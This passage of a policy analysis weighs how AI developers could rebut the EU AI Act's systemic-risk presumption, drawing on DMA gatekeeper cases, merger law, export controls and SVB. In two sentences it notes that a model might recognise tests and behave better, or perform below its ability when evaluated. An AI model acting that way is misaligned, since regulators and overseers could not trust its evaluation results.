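The calculation so far shows how much evidence a rebuttal needs, but not who should supply it. The economic argument for requiring it from the developer comes from contract law. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used the term "penalty default" for a rule that lawmakers choose because one side would dislike it and so have a reason to reveal what it knows.

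Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill owner sued a carrier for profits lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that a customer could not recover such unusual losses unless the carrier had known of the circumstances that made them likely. Customers with a lot to lose from delay therefore have to tell the carrier, which can then charge more or take greater care.

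Karkkainen (2006) extends the idea to regulation in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*. California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law, requires businesses to warn people whom they expose to listed toxic chemicals unless they can show that the exposure poses no significant risk. The state agency may set numerical exposure limits, and a business that stays within them does not have to give a warning. Companies that would normally resist such limits therefore had a reason to help write them, and California set nearly 300.

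Similarly, a developer with a weak model can escape the EU's systemic-risk duties by disclosing its forecasts, training methods and test results, which the Commission would otherwise have to extract. The rule may also lead a developer to run tests it would not have run without it.

Courts have sometimes presumed fault even when its probability was low. Salop describes a 1944 California medical case in which any one of five doctors could have been negligent. The chance that a particular doctor was to blame was only 20%, but the court presumed negligence, which pushed the doctors to explain what had happened.

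The information argument supports a burden of production more clearly than a burden of persuasion. Once a developer has handed over everything it knows, making it lose when the evidence is evenly balanced will not bring out any more, so the burden of persuasion has to be justified by the harm that wrong decisions would do. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) considers shifting the burden of persuasion as well in copyright disputes over training data, because only the developer has the training records. It cites an American patent rule under which a manufacturer that may have used someone else's patented process must prove that it did not, once the patent owner has made an initial showing. Shifting the burden of persuasion makes most sense when a company could conceal records without being detected.

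### Proving a negative

A developer might object that it can't prove a model lacks a dangerous ability. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task and repeating the result, but if they fail, they may just have asked the wrong questions. *SB 1047*'s original exemption had this problem. *Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers could justify releasing advanced models, quotes the bill's demand for a determination that "excludes hazardous capabilities".

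How serious the objection is depends on how often a dangerous model would reveal itself. Kaur compares a model that produces harmful outputs at a certain rate with an acceptable one that does so half as often. The table applies Kaur's formula to the required ratios from the worked example, and gives the number of prompts a model would have to answer without a single harmful output:

| Rate of harmful outputs from the dangerous model | Prompts needed for a ratio of 2.25 | Prompts needed for a ratio of 36 |
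| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 160 | 710 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 7,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 72,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 160,000 | 720,000 |

For common harms, a developer can show well enough with a modest test that the model doesn't produce them. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful output would be. For very rare harms, the test becomes impractically large. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts would not be enough to meet either required ratio. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons is that rare, because nobody has reliably measured most of these rates. If it is that rare, developers will need other evidence, such as attacks on the model by experts who know what to look for. All these figures assume that the model doesn't recognise the test and behave better during it.

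Small human trials have a similar weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to measure uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with a model than with tools such as web search. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A negative result would then be 19 times as likely if the model had no effect as if it had the smallest worrying one (0.95 / 0.05). With only a 50% chance of detection, the ratio would fall to 1.9, too low for either version of the worked example. They therefore object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, and ask developers to show instead that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

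Lawmakers can also make a presumption easier to rebut by not requiring certainty. Wasil, Clymer and Krueger (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that developers show that risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence could include a model's outputs, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security and emergency plans. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise makes developers responsible for demonstrating safety while governments decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer can meet such a standard without proving that a dangerous ability is impossible. Security and emergency plans would not help it rebut the EU presumption, though, because the Commission counts safeguards only towards meeting the duties.

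### The cost to small developers

Evidence is expensive, and a smaller company doesn't pay much less for it. Suppose a rebuttal costs $300,000 to prepare and has a 60% chance of success. It is worth filing only if the duties would cost more than $500,000, so some developers of harmless models will comply without objecting. Kaplow notes that such application costs change who comes before a regulator. They also weaken the information argument. A developer that didn't file a cheap rebuttal would seem to have something to hide, but it may simply be unable to afford an expensive one.

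Karkkainen reports that the risk assessments needed to prove an exposure safe under Proposition 65 are often beyond the abilities of an ordinary polluting facility. The law exempts businesses with fewer than ten employees, and the published exposure limits spare others from making the scientific case themselves.

The published limits are the better template for AI regulation, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's. A regulator could provide a standard test, run it at public expense and state in advance which results would rebut the presumption. The regulator would have to keep some questions secret and limit the number of attempts.

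### Disagreement about the size of the harm

The formula requires a value for H, and people who accept the same test results can disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The table shows how much this changes the worked example:

| H compared with C | Cut-off probability | Required ratio if 80% are dangerous | Required ratio if 20% are dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 50% | 4 | None, as the duties should not apply |
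| 9 times | 10% | 36 | 2.25 |
| 99 times | 1% | 396 | 24.75 |

A single pass on the test with a ratio of 4.5 would rebut a well-placed presumption if the two mistakes were equally serious. If H were 99 times C, the same pass would not rebut even the outdated presumption.

*Probability, Presumptions and Evidentiary Burdens in Antitrust Analysis* (2021) describes how American antitrust standards became more permissive from the 1970s, under the influence of critics who assumed that wrongly condemning a company did far more harm than missing a violation. AI law could loosen in the same way, without any change to the statute, if officials came to believe that H was small.

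Salop suggests treating false alarms and missed violations as equally serious by default, because their effects on future behaviour are hard to estimate. For dangerous AI capabilities, Vaccaro and colleagues instead consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. The difference makes sense if the harm is irreversible, as it would be after the release of a biological weapon. A missed antitrust violation can be less serious because, as Salop points out, new competitors can sometimes quickly undo the effects of anticompetitive conduct.

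C is uncertain too. It should include useful models that developers never train because they expect to lose the argument, just as Kaplow counts the drug research that a strict approval process discourages. But strictness may also discourage dangerous projects, which is a reason to keep the standard.

A regulator that cannot settle on one value for the ratio of H to C could publish a range and accept only rebuttals that succeed at every value in it. If H is between 9 and 99 times C, and 20% of the models above the line are dangerous, a developer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25. Two independent passes on the example test, with a combined ratio of 20.25, would fall just short, and three would be enough.

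## What happened when other regulators let companies rebut a presumption?

The closest precedent for the AI Act's rebuttal procedure is the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose wording the Commission reused in its AI guidelines. The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies whose services other businesses depend on to reach customers. It presumes a company is a gatekeeper once its size and user numbers pass certain thresholds. Companies have been contesting that presumption since 2023 and have succeeded for at least 12 services.

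### The DMA's thresholds and its rebuttal test

A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU's internal market, run a service that is an important gateway between businesses and their customers, and hold an entrenched and durable position. These are matters of judgement, so the DMA attaches a numerical presumption to each. The General Court (2024), the EU's lower court, set them out in its judgment on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok:

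| What the DMA presumes | When the presumption applies |
| --- | --- |
| Significant impact | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; and the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users a year |
| Entrenched and durable position | The user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

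A company that passes the thresholds must notify the Commission and can attach a rebuttal under Article 3(5). The rebuttal must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, exceptionally, the company's service does not meet the underlying conditions because of the circumstances in which it operates. Officials have 45 working days to assess these arguments, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

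According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission can then reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question, accept strong ones outright, or open a market investigation, in which it collects evidence from competitors and customers. The investigation has an indicative deadline of five months.

A company's duties for a service begin six months after the Commission lists the service in a designation decision, so the company has none while the Commission considers its rebuttal. AI developers have less to gain from a slow procedure, because their duties under the AI Act continue until the Commission accepts a rebuttal. The Commission can reject weak arguments without an investigation, which limits how much time a company can gain by making them.

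### Which rebuttals succeeded

| Service | Result | Time from notification to decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samsung's browser, Gmail, Outlook.com | Accepted outright, September 2023 | About two months |
| Microsoft's Edge, Bing and Microsoft Advertising | Accepted after an investigation, February 2024 | 224 days |
| Apple's iMessage | Accepted after an investigation, February 2024 | About seven months |
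| X Ads, TikTok Ads | Accepted outright, May 2024 | About two and a half months |
| X (the social network) | Accepted after an investigation, October 2024 | About seven and a half months |
| Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Accepted outright, February 2026 | 70 days |
| TikTok | Rejected, September 2023 | 64 days |
| Meta's Messenger | Rejected, September 2023 | About two months |

At the end of 2025, seven gatekeepers had 23 listed services between them. Twelve successful rebuttals is a lot by comparison, and the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* cites some of them to show that the DMA does not target American companies. But the twelve rebuttals do not give a reliable success rate, because a company with a hopeless case has little reason to argue it.

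Every service that reached a market investigation under this procedure avoided designation. The investigations may have been too lenient, or the Commission may have opened them only when the company already had a good case. The Edge investigation, which has the fullest public record, points towards the second explanation.

Microsoft notified Edge on 3 July 2023 because the browser had enough users to pass the thresholds. But PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) reports that Edge accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe in December 2022, compared with 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. Even on Windows computers, where Microsoft preinstalls Edge and promotes it heavily, people spent 20% to 30% of their browsing time in Edge and 50% to 60% in Chrome.

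Besides Microsoft's own figures, the Commission used data from StatCounter, an outside company that measures web traffic, and checked that data against other sources. It also sent questions to rival browser makers, website owners and software developers. Fewer than a third of the business users and other participants who replied thought Edge was important or crucial.

Microsoft also argued that it had limited control over how Edge displays websites. This depends on the browser's engine, the software that turns a site's code into a page. Edge uses an engine called Blink, which an outside project manages. Microsoft can propose changes to Blink, but one of the project's administrators has to approve them. The Commission accepted this as a further reason not to treat Edge as an important gateway.

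Apple won on similar grounds with less dispute. The European Commission's *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026) cites the relatively low use of Apple Maps in the EU and the very limited scale of Apple Ads as reasons not to designate them.

In these cases, the company exceeded a numerical threshold but showed that its service was small compared with the leading ones. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can similarly try to show that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. The DMA record suggests that the Commission will accept such a comparison when the gap is large and outside data confirm it.

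TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, and had quickly grown to half the size of Facebook and Instagram. Its owner, ByteDance, could not point to a large gap, so it made other arguments. The Commission rejected all of them without an investigation.

### The 2024 ByteDance judgment

ByteDance made a different argument against each presumption. It said its impact on the European market was not significant, because most of its market value came from China and its EU turnover was low. It said TikTok was not an important gateway, because many of its users were also on other social networks, where businesses could reach them. It said its position was not entrenched, because Meta and Google had copied TikTok's short videos with Reels and Shorts, which were growing fast.

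The General Court first had to decide what kinds of argument a company may use. Under the DMA's preamble, the Commission should consider only arguments that relate directly to the numerical criteria. ByteDance feared that this would exclude any argument not expressed in figures, but the court held that such arguments are allowed if they relate directly to one of the presumptions. The preamble does exclude economic arguments about how to define the market, and arguments that the company's conduct makes it more efficient.

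The preamble also lists examples of admissible evidence, but the court held that a company can use other evidence too. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the preamble lists only the number of years in which the service met the user thresholds. But meeting them for three years is what triggers the presumption. If a company could use no other evidence, the court reasoned, it could not rebut the presumption in practice, which would be contrary to Article 3(5).

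The court also held that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. ByteDance had argued that raising doubts should be enough, at least to obtain a market investigation. The court disagreed because the DMA uses the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly". But it said that requiring a company to rebut a presumption once and for all would be too strict.

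ByteDance lost on the facts. The court agreed that ByteDance could use its wealth from China to strengthen TikTok in Europe, and that ByteDance had the burden of showing that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this. TikTok's rapid growth suggested that they did not. The growth also undermined the argument about competitors, because TikTok kept gaining users after Reels and Shorts appeared. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) adds that young users in particular spent more time on TikTok than on other social networks.

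The Commission made a legal error when it dismissed ByteDance's EU turnover as irrelevant because the company's market value was enough to trigger the presumption. The court held that low turnover could help rebut the presumption but was not enough alone. It still upheld the designation because ByteDance's other arguments had failed, so the error could not have changed the result.

If the courts read the AI guidelines in the same way, an AI developer will need more than one promising benchmark result but less than conclusive proof. Under the DMA, however, a company that meets this standard may get only a market investigation, during which officials can look for evidence on both sides. The AI Act has no separate investigation stage, so the Commission may have to apply the same wording to decide whether the model is exempt. It would have good reason to read that wording more strictly when the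 model is dangerous.

### ByteDance's appeal

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, where 15 judges heard the case on 12 May 2026. Its lawyers argued that under Article 3(5) a company has to prove an exceptional case to escape designation, but needs only relevant arguments supported by evidence to get a market investigation. The Commission replied that Article 3(5) contains a single test, and that the company bears the burden of proof throughout, including during an investigation.

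A company has one chance to file its evidence and cannot know in advance how much the Commission will want. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views on 26 July 2023, and ByteDance replied a week later. ByteDance complains that the final decision relied on five new facts, taken from online articles and blogs, that the company had no chance to answer. A company also can't fill gaps in its filing later, because the General Court does not accept new rebuttal evidence. The AI Act reduces this problem by requiring the Commission to send the developer a draft decision and give it access to the file.

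ByteDance and the Commission also argued about how much competition TikTok faces. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports ByteDance's claim that 70% to 80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms, so businesses can reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer answered that particular groups may still depend on TikTok. ByteDance warned that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as established giants, according to Courthouse News. The Commission replied that the law is meant to apply before a platform becomes untouchable.

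On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended that it dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi accepted the "high degree of plausibility" standard. The court had asked for his views on only part of the case, so he gave no opinion on three parts of ByteDance's argument. The judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. The article said in October that they would rule in the coming months, but they do not appear to have ruled by early December.

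### Challenges to the Commission's own reasoning

In June 2026 the General Court upheld Messenger's designation but annulled that of Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. Five weeks before the designation in September 2023, Meta had limited the number of items each user could list, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the Commission was wrong to rely only on data from the previous three years and had not properly explained why the change made no difference.

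By then the ruling made little practical difference. Meta had taken further steps to remove business users from Marketplace, and the Commission had taken it off the list in April 2025 because it had fewer than 10,000 of them in 2024. Apple instead tried to avoid the duties by arguing that its five app stores, for the iPhone, iPad and other devices, were separate services, so that only the iPhone store would pass the thresholds. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) reports that the General Court treated the stores as one service because they all connect developers with users.

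The Marketplace case is a warning for AI regulators because models change faster than online marketplaces. If a developer removes a capability or retrains a model shortly before a decision, the Commission may have to explain why the older evidence still applies.

Competitors can also challenge the Commission's decision to accept a rebuttal. Opera, a rival browser maker, sued over the decision to exempt Edge. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show its users a list of alternative browsers, and Opera would probably have been on it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), the General Court held in September that Opera was entitled to sue but that the Commission's decision was correct.

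The court also held that the Commission must use its own powers to establish the facts during a market investigation, rather than wait for the company to supply evidence. But it doesn't have to search for everything that might conceivably be relevant.

The DMA, like the AI Act, lets the Commission designate a service that falls below the quantitative thresholds. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud computing services. In this kind of investigation, the company does not start with the burden of proof. The indicative deadline is twelve months instead of five, which is a rough measure of how much work a presumption saves.

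### American merger law

Since *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), American courts have presumed that certain large mergers are harmful. The merger in that case would have given one bank at least 30% of the business in the Philadelphia area. The Supreme Court held that when a merger creates a firm with an undue share of the market and significantly increases concentration, courts must block it unless evidence clearly shows that it is unlikely to harm competition. The word "clearly" made the presumption hard to rebut, as "manifestly" does in the DMA.

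The federal appeals court in Washington relaxed that standard in *United States v. Baker Hughes* (1990), a case about makers of underground drilling rigs. The government wanted the companies to show clearly that new competitors would enter the market quickly and effectively. The court rejected this requirement because it would in effect have moved the burden of persuasion to the companies. The companies only had to produce evidence that market shares gave a misleading picture of future competition, and the government then had to prove that the merger would do harm. The court also held that companies need more evidence when the government's initial case is stronger, so a merger just above the line is easier to defend than one that creates a near-monopoly.

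A federal judge still relied on the presumption in December 2024 when halting the supermarket chain Kroger's purchase of its rival Albertsons. But in 2020 another judge found that T-Mobile and Sprint had rebutted it, and let the two phone companies merge.

The antitrust agencies set their own numbers in guidelines. The 2023 version, which the Federal Trade Commission's new chairman kept in force in February 2025, uses an index that adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. It presumes harm if a merger raises the index by more than 100 and either takes it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. A merger between firms with 20% and 15% of a market would raise the index by

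2 × 20 × 15 = 600,

and the new firm would have 35%, so the presumption would apply. The 2010 guidelines had set their main presumption at an index above 2,500 and an increase of more than 200.

Guidelines do not bind courts, so the agencies could lower the thresholds but could not overturn *Baker Hughes*. AI regulators may be in the same position. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, but the courts will ultimately decide how much evidence a developer needs to rebut the presumption.

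### Parent companies and cartels

The EU's presumption that a parent company controls a wholly owned subsidiary has been much harder to rebut. The Court of Justice confirmed it in *Akzo Nobel* (2009), a cartel case. To rebut it, the parent must show that the subsidiary decided its own conduct on the market.

Parent companies have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the subsidiary had its own managers and set its own prices. That is rarely enough, because the courts consider all the economic, organisational and legal links between the two companies. Ordinary features of a corporate group, such as shared directors or regular financial reports, can therefore count against the parent. The parent has to prove that it did not use a power it plainly had, and if it gave no instructions, it will have few documents to show this.

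The courts do require the Commission to answer a parent company's evidence properly. In *Elf Aquitaine* (2011), the Court of Justice annulled a decision against a French oil company because the Commission had not adequately explained why it rejected the company's arguments. The ruling did not establish that the subsidiary had been independent, so it is consistent with Ysewyn's finding that no parent with a 100% stake had rebutted the presumption by 2018.

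The General Court's approach to the DMA is more favourable to companies than the approach in the cartel cases. The General Court rejected a reading of the DMA that would have left companies with no useful evidence to submit. In cartel cases, a parent company can submit almost any evidence, but the courts treat most of it as insufficient. An AI presumption could become hard to rebut in the same way if the Commission accepted benchmark results in principle but always found some capability that the benchmarks might have missed.

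### American mortgages

American mortgage rules are unusual because they contain both a fixed line and a rebuttable presumption. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required lenders to make a reasonable effort to check that borrowers could repay. Borrowers could sue lenders that didn't. Since January 2014, lenders have been able to protect themselves by making a "qualified mortgage", which must avoid certain risky features and meet other conditions.

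The protection is stronger for cheaper loans. For most ordinary mortgages, the lender has a safe harbour if the annual cost is less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark for low-risk borrowers. The borrower then can't argue that the lender failed to check her ability to repay. If the loan costs more, the lender has only a rebuttable presumption. The borrower can overcome it by showing that, given what the lender knew at the time, her income and debts left her too little to live on. With a benchmark of 6%, a loan at 7.2% would be in the safe harbour and one at 7.8% would have only the presumption.

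The best-known study of the rules' effects, *Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2020), concerns loans with no protection. Under the original rules, a loan generally qualified for protection only if the borrower's total debt payments were no more than 43% of income. Loans that the government-backed mortgage companies could buy were temporarily exempt from this limit, so it mainly affected very large mortgages. The study compared loans on either side of the limit.

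The study found that interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but about 15% of this part of the market disappeared. Of the remaining borrowers, 20% reduced their debt relative to their income. Some lenders responded to the extra legal risk by no longer making these loans, rather than just charging more for them.

The study does not isolate the effect of offering a rebuttable presumption instead of a safe harbour, so it cannot show how much lending the presumption's weaker protection discouraged. But it shows that companies may stay on the safe side of a line even when the measured cost of crossing it is small. An AI developer might keep a model below 10^25 FLOP to avoid having to argue with the Commission, even if it would probably win.

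Regulators later replaced the 43% limit with a limit based on the loan's price, but kept the boundary between the safe harbour and the rebuttable presumption at 1.5 percentage points. Lenders can calculate its price precisely before they offer the loan, so they know which protection they will have. Capability tests would not give an AI developer the same certainty.

### What kept the presumptions meaningful

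The DMA and American merger law avoided both extremes because a company could rebut the presumption by proving a specific fact. Microsoft could show that few people used Edge compared with Chrome, and merging companies can show that market shares overstate their strength. A parent company accused of sharing responsibility for a cartel has no comparable fact to prove. For AI, this is a reason to tell developers which comparisons would rebut the presumption, such as scoring well below the leading models on a named set of tests.

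The burden also has to be high enough to deter weak filings. ByteDance's proposed standard of mere doubt would have let almost any large company obtain an investigation and at least five more months without duties. *Baker Hughes* set a lower burden for companies, but the government could still prove its case at a full trial. The AI Act gives the Commission no such second stage, so a light burden would be riskier there.

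The DMA's 45-working-day deadline has prevented long delays in deciding rebuttals, though an investigation takes longer. Article 52 of the AI Act sets no such deadline. Developers must comply while they wait, so a slow decision by the Commission would harm the developer of a weak model more than it would endanger the public.

The Commission publishes its DMA decisions with the confidential parts removed, so later companies can learn which arguments worked and competitors can object. It has no duty to publish its decisions on AI rebuttals. If it kept them all confidential, outsiders could not tell whether it was accepting every rebuttal or none.

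The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. StatCounter can estimate a browser's use without Microsoft's help, and website owners can see which browsers their visitors use. A model's dangerous capabilities are harder to observe from outside the company that built it. Poor testing can also make a model look less capable than it is, and the model may perform below its ability when tested, whereas a company would find it hard to make a popular browser look unpopular. The Commission would therefore need more access to the model, and more technical staff, to judge an AI rebuttal as confidently as it judged Microsoft's.

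If the Commission was wrong about Edge, Opera lost some potential users, and the Commission can reconsider its decision. But wrongly exempting a dangerous AI model could cause harm that no later decision can undo.

A court challenge to such a mistake is less likely under the AI Act. Opera could sue because the decision on Edge directly affected its business, and an AI developer can sue if its rebuttal is rejected. But the Act's systemic-risk duties mainly protect the public, and a person who fears a future cyberattack probably couldn't sue over a wrongly granted exemption, because she would struggle to show that it affects her individually.

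Court review is also slow compared with AI development. The General Court decided ByteDance's case within eight months under an expedited procedure, but took more than two years to decide Opera's and about two and a half to decide Meta's. TikTok and Edge changed little while the cases were pending. Over the same period, the most advanced AI model would have become an ordinary one, and the original test results would have little relevance to what its developer was then selling.

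## What happened when other regulators relied on a fixed number?

A fixed threshold avoids the arguments that ByteDance and Opera took to court, but somebody still has to choose the number and keep it sensible. American regulators have used fixed numbers for decades to decide which computers need an export licence, which banks need stricter supervision and which factories need an air-pollution permit. Ordinary computers came to exceed the export threshold, Congress raised the banking threshold to reduce the burden on banks, and the pollution threshold became unworkable when the government applied it to carbon dioxide.

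### Computer exports

The computer controls are the closest precedent for AI because they also counted operations. Officials rated each machine in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence for sales above a set speed. In January 1996 they raised the general limit from 1,500 to 2,000 MTOPS and sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy almost nothing. The third tier included China, Russia and India, and its limit for civilian buyers rose quickly:

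| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
| --- | --- |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years. It tripled in under five months between August 2000 and the President's sixth revision. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put that revision into effect.

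Congress had tried to slow this down in 1997 by requiring the President to justify each increase in a report on the computers' foreign availability, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. Exporters also had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a machine above a separate notice level to a third-tier country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The notice level could rise only 180 days after the President's report, a wait that Congress later cut to 60 days. The licensing limit could rise at once, and it went to 28,000 in August 2000. The notice level did not reach that figure until February 2001, after the President had already announced an increase to 85,000.

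The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, was not persuaded by the reports. Its *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses that ran on computers up to the new limit, and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security. The administration had chosen 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to mass-produce a 26,000 MTOPS machine by early 2001. There is a sensible argument for letting the limit follow the market, since a government can't control a product that anyone can buy, but a computer that can help design a submarine is just as useful for that purpose after shops start selling it. Lawmakers who raise an AI threshold because too many models exceed it face the same objection, unless they have also checked that the newly exempt models are harmless.

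The controls also applied to one machine at a time. By 1999 engineers had linked readily available computers into systems that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit announced in August 2000. An Indian facility on the government's list of risky buyers was advertising such a system. Officials at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that these systems were harder to run than to build, so the limit may still have caused some inconvenience. Training compute avoids this flaw because it is totaled across all chips, so 10,000 slow chips count as much as 1,000 chips that are ten times faster. The nearest AI equivalent to linking computers is running many copies of a model together after training, which none of the AI laws discussed earlier counts.

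MTOPS was a poor measure even of single machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored factors such as how fast the processor could fetch data from memory. In 1997 an expert group found that actual performance could differ from the MTOPS figure by a factor of two, but the government kept using the measure for years. After the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for better analysis. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) then raised its general control level from 28,000 to 190,000 as well.

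The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS more than five years after GAO had called it outdated. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, uses weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). It multiplies each processor's speed at 64-bit arithmetic by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, or by 0.3 for others, then adds the results. Measuring 64-bit speed suited scientific simulation, which needs very precise numbers. AI training mostly uses numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so the new formula was a poor guide to which chips were good for AI.

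### AI chips designed to fit the limit

The Commerce Department used a third measure when it restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022, under the presumption of denial described earlier. It multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The rule covered a chip if this score was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The A100 met both conditions. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. It later reduced the data exchange speed of its next chip, the H100, and called that version the H800. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, on H800s.

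In October 2023 the department dropped the data-rate condition, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to trigger the controls. It also set lower limits for chips with high performance for their size, because a buyer could otherwise combine several small chips to replace a large one. The new limits covered the GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. For data centres it designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and so scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the controls started for a chip with its performance density.

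The limit still restricted calculating speed. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's, which makes it much worse for training large models. But Nvidia gave it faster memory than the H100. That helps it run a finished model, because generating text requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly. When the government required licences for the H20 in April 2025, it also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. By then, officials had spent two and a half years adding features they had left out of the rules, each time after seeing what Nvidia built.

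AI developers could respond to a training threshold in the same way, by putting more effort into whatever the count omits. Officials would find those changes harder to see than changes to a chip, because a chip's specifications are public and anyone can test a chip they have bought.

### Bank supervision and Silicon Valley Bank

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter rules on bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Enhanced Prudential Regulation of Large Banks* explains that the new law exempted banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets and gave the Federal Reserve discretion over those with between $100 billion and $250 billion.

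The Federal Reserve describes this discretion as a power to "rebut the statutory presumption". The presumption favoured the banks, and the Fed had to act to overcome it. It did so in 2019 with a general rule that sorted large banks into four categories by assets and other signs of risk, with lighter standards for the lowest category.

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which mostly served technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank failed the next day. Its holding company had about $212 billion in assets, including about $209 billion at the bank itself. Both figures were below the new general threshold and more than four times the old one.

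The Fed's first review appeared in April 2023 under Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. It compared the rules that applied to SVB with those that would have applied without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

| Requirement | When SVB failed | Under the earlier rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stress test run by the Fed | First one due in 2024 | From 2020, every year |
| Stress tests run by the bank | Tests of its liquidity only | Annual and mid-year tests of its capital as well |
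| Enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis | Not yet in force for SVB | In force; SVB would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023 |
| Losses on securities available for sale | SVB could leave them out of its capital | Would have cut its capital by $1.9 billion |

Under the earlier rules, the last two requirements applied to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure, so they did not depend on the $50 billion line. SVB passed the foreign exposure threshold in 2020, though the Federal Reserve acknowledges that SVB might have kept its exposure down to avoid the requirements. The $50 billion line mattered more for supervision. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the review, the Fed raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion in 2018, which delayed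 tougher expectations for SVB by at least three years. When SVB moved into the higher group in 2021, its supervisory team grew from about 8 people to 20.

People still disagree about whether this weakened supervision enough to matter. In his review, Barr blamed SVB's managers first, then supervisors who underestimated the bank's problems and were slow to make it fix them. He also blamed the looser rules and a change in culture under his predecessor, Randal Quarles, when staff felt they needed more proof before acting. The Congressional Research Service (2023) had already reported the opposing argument, that the ordinary supervision every bank receives should have caught problems as basic as SVB's. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2023) that June, Michelle Bowman, another member of its board, complained that one member had produced the review and the others had no chance to contribute.

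Bowman now has Barr's old job, and in September 2026 she announced preliminary findings from a new review by an outside firm, Starling. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the review attributed the delays to confusion over who could make decisions and to a longstanding culture in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. It found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had objected to Starling's connections with Quarles, said the review appeared to "rewrite history".

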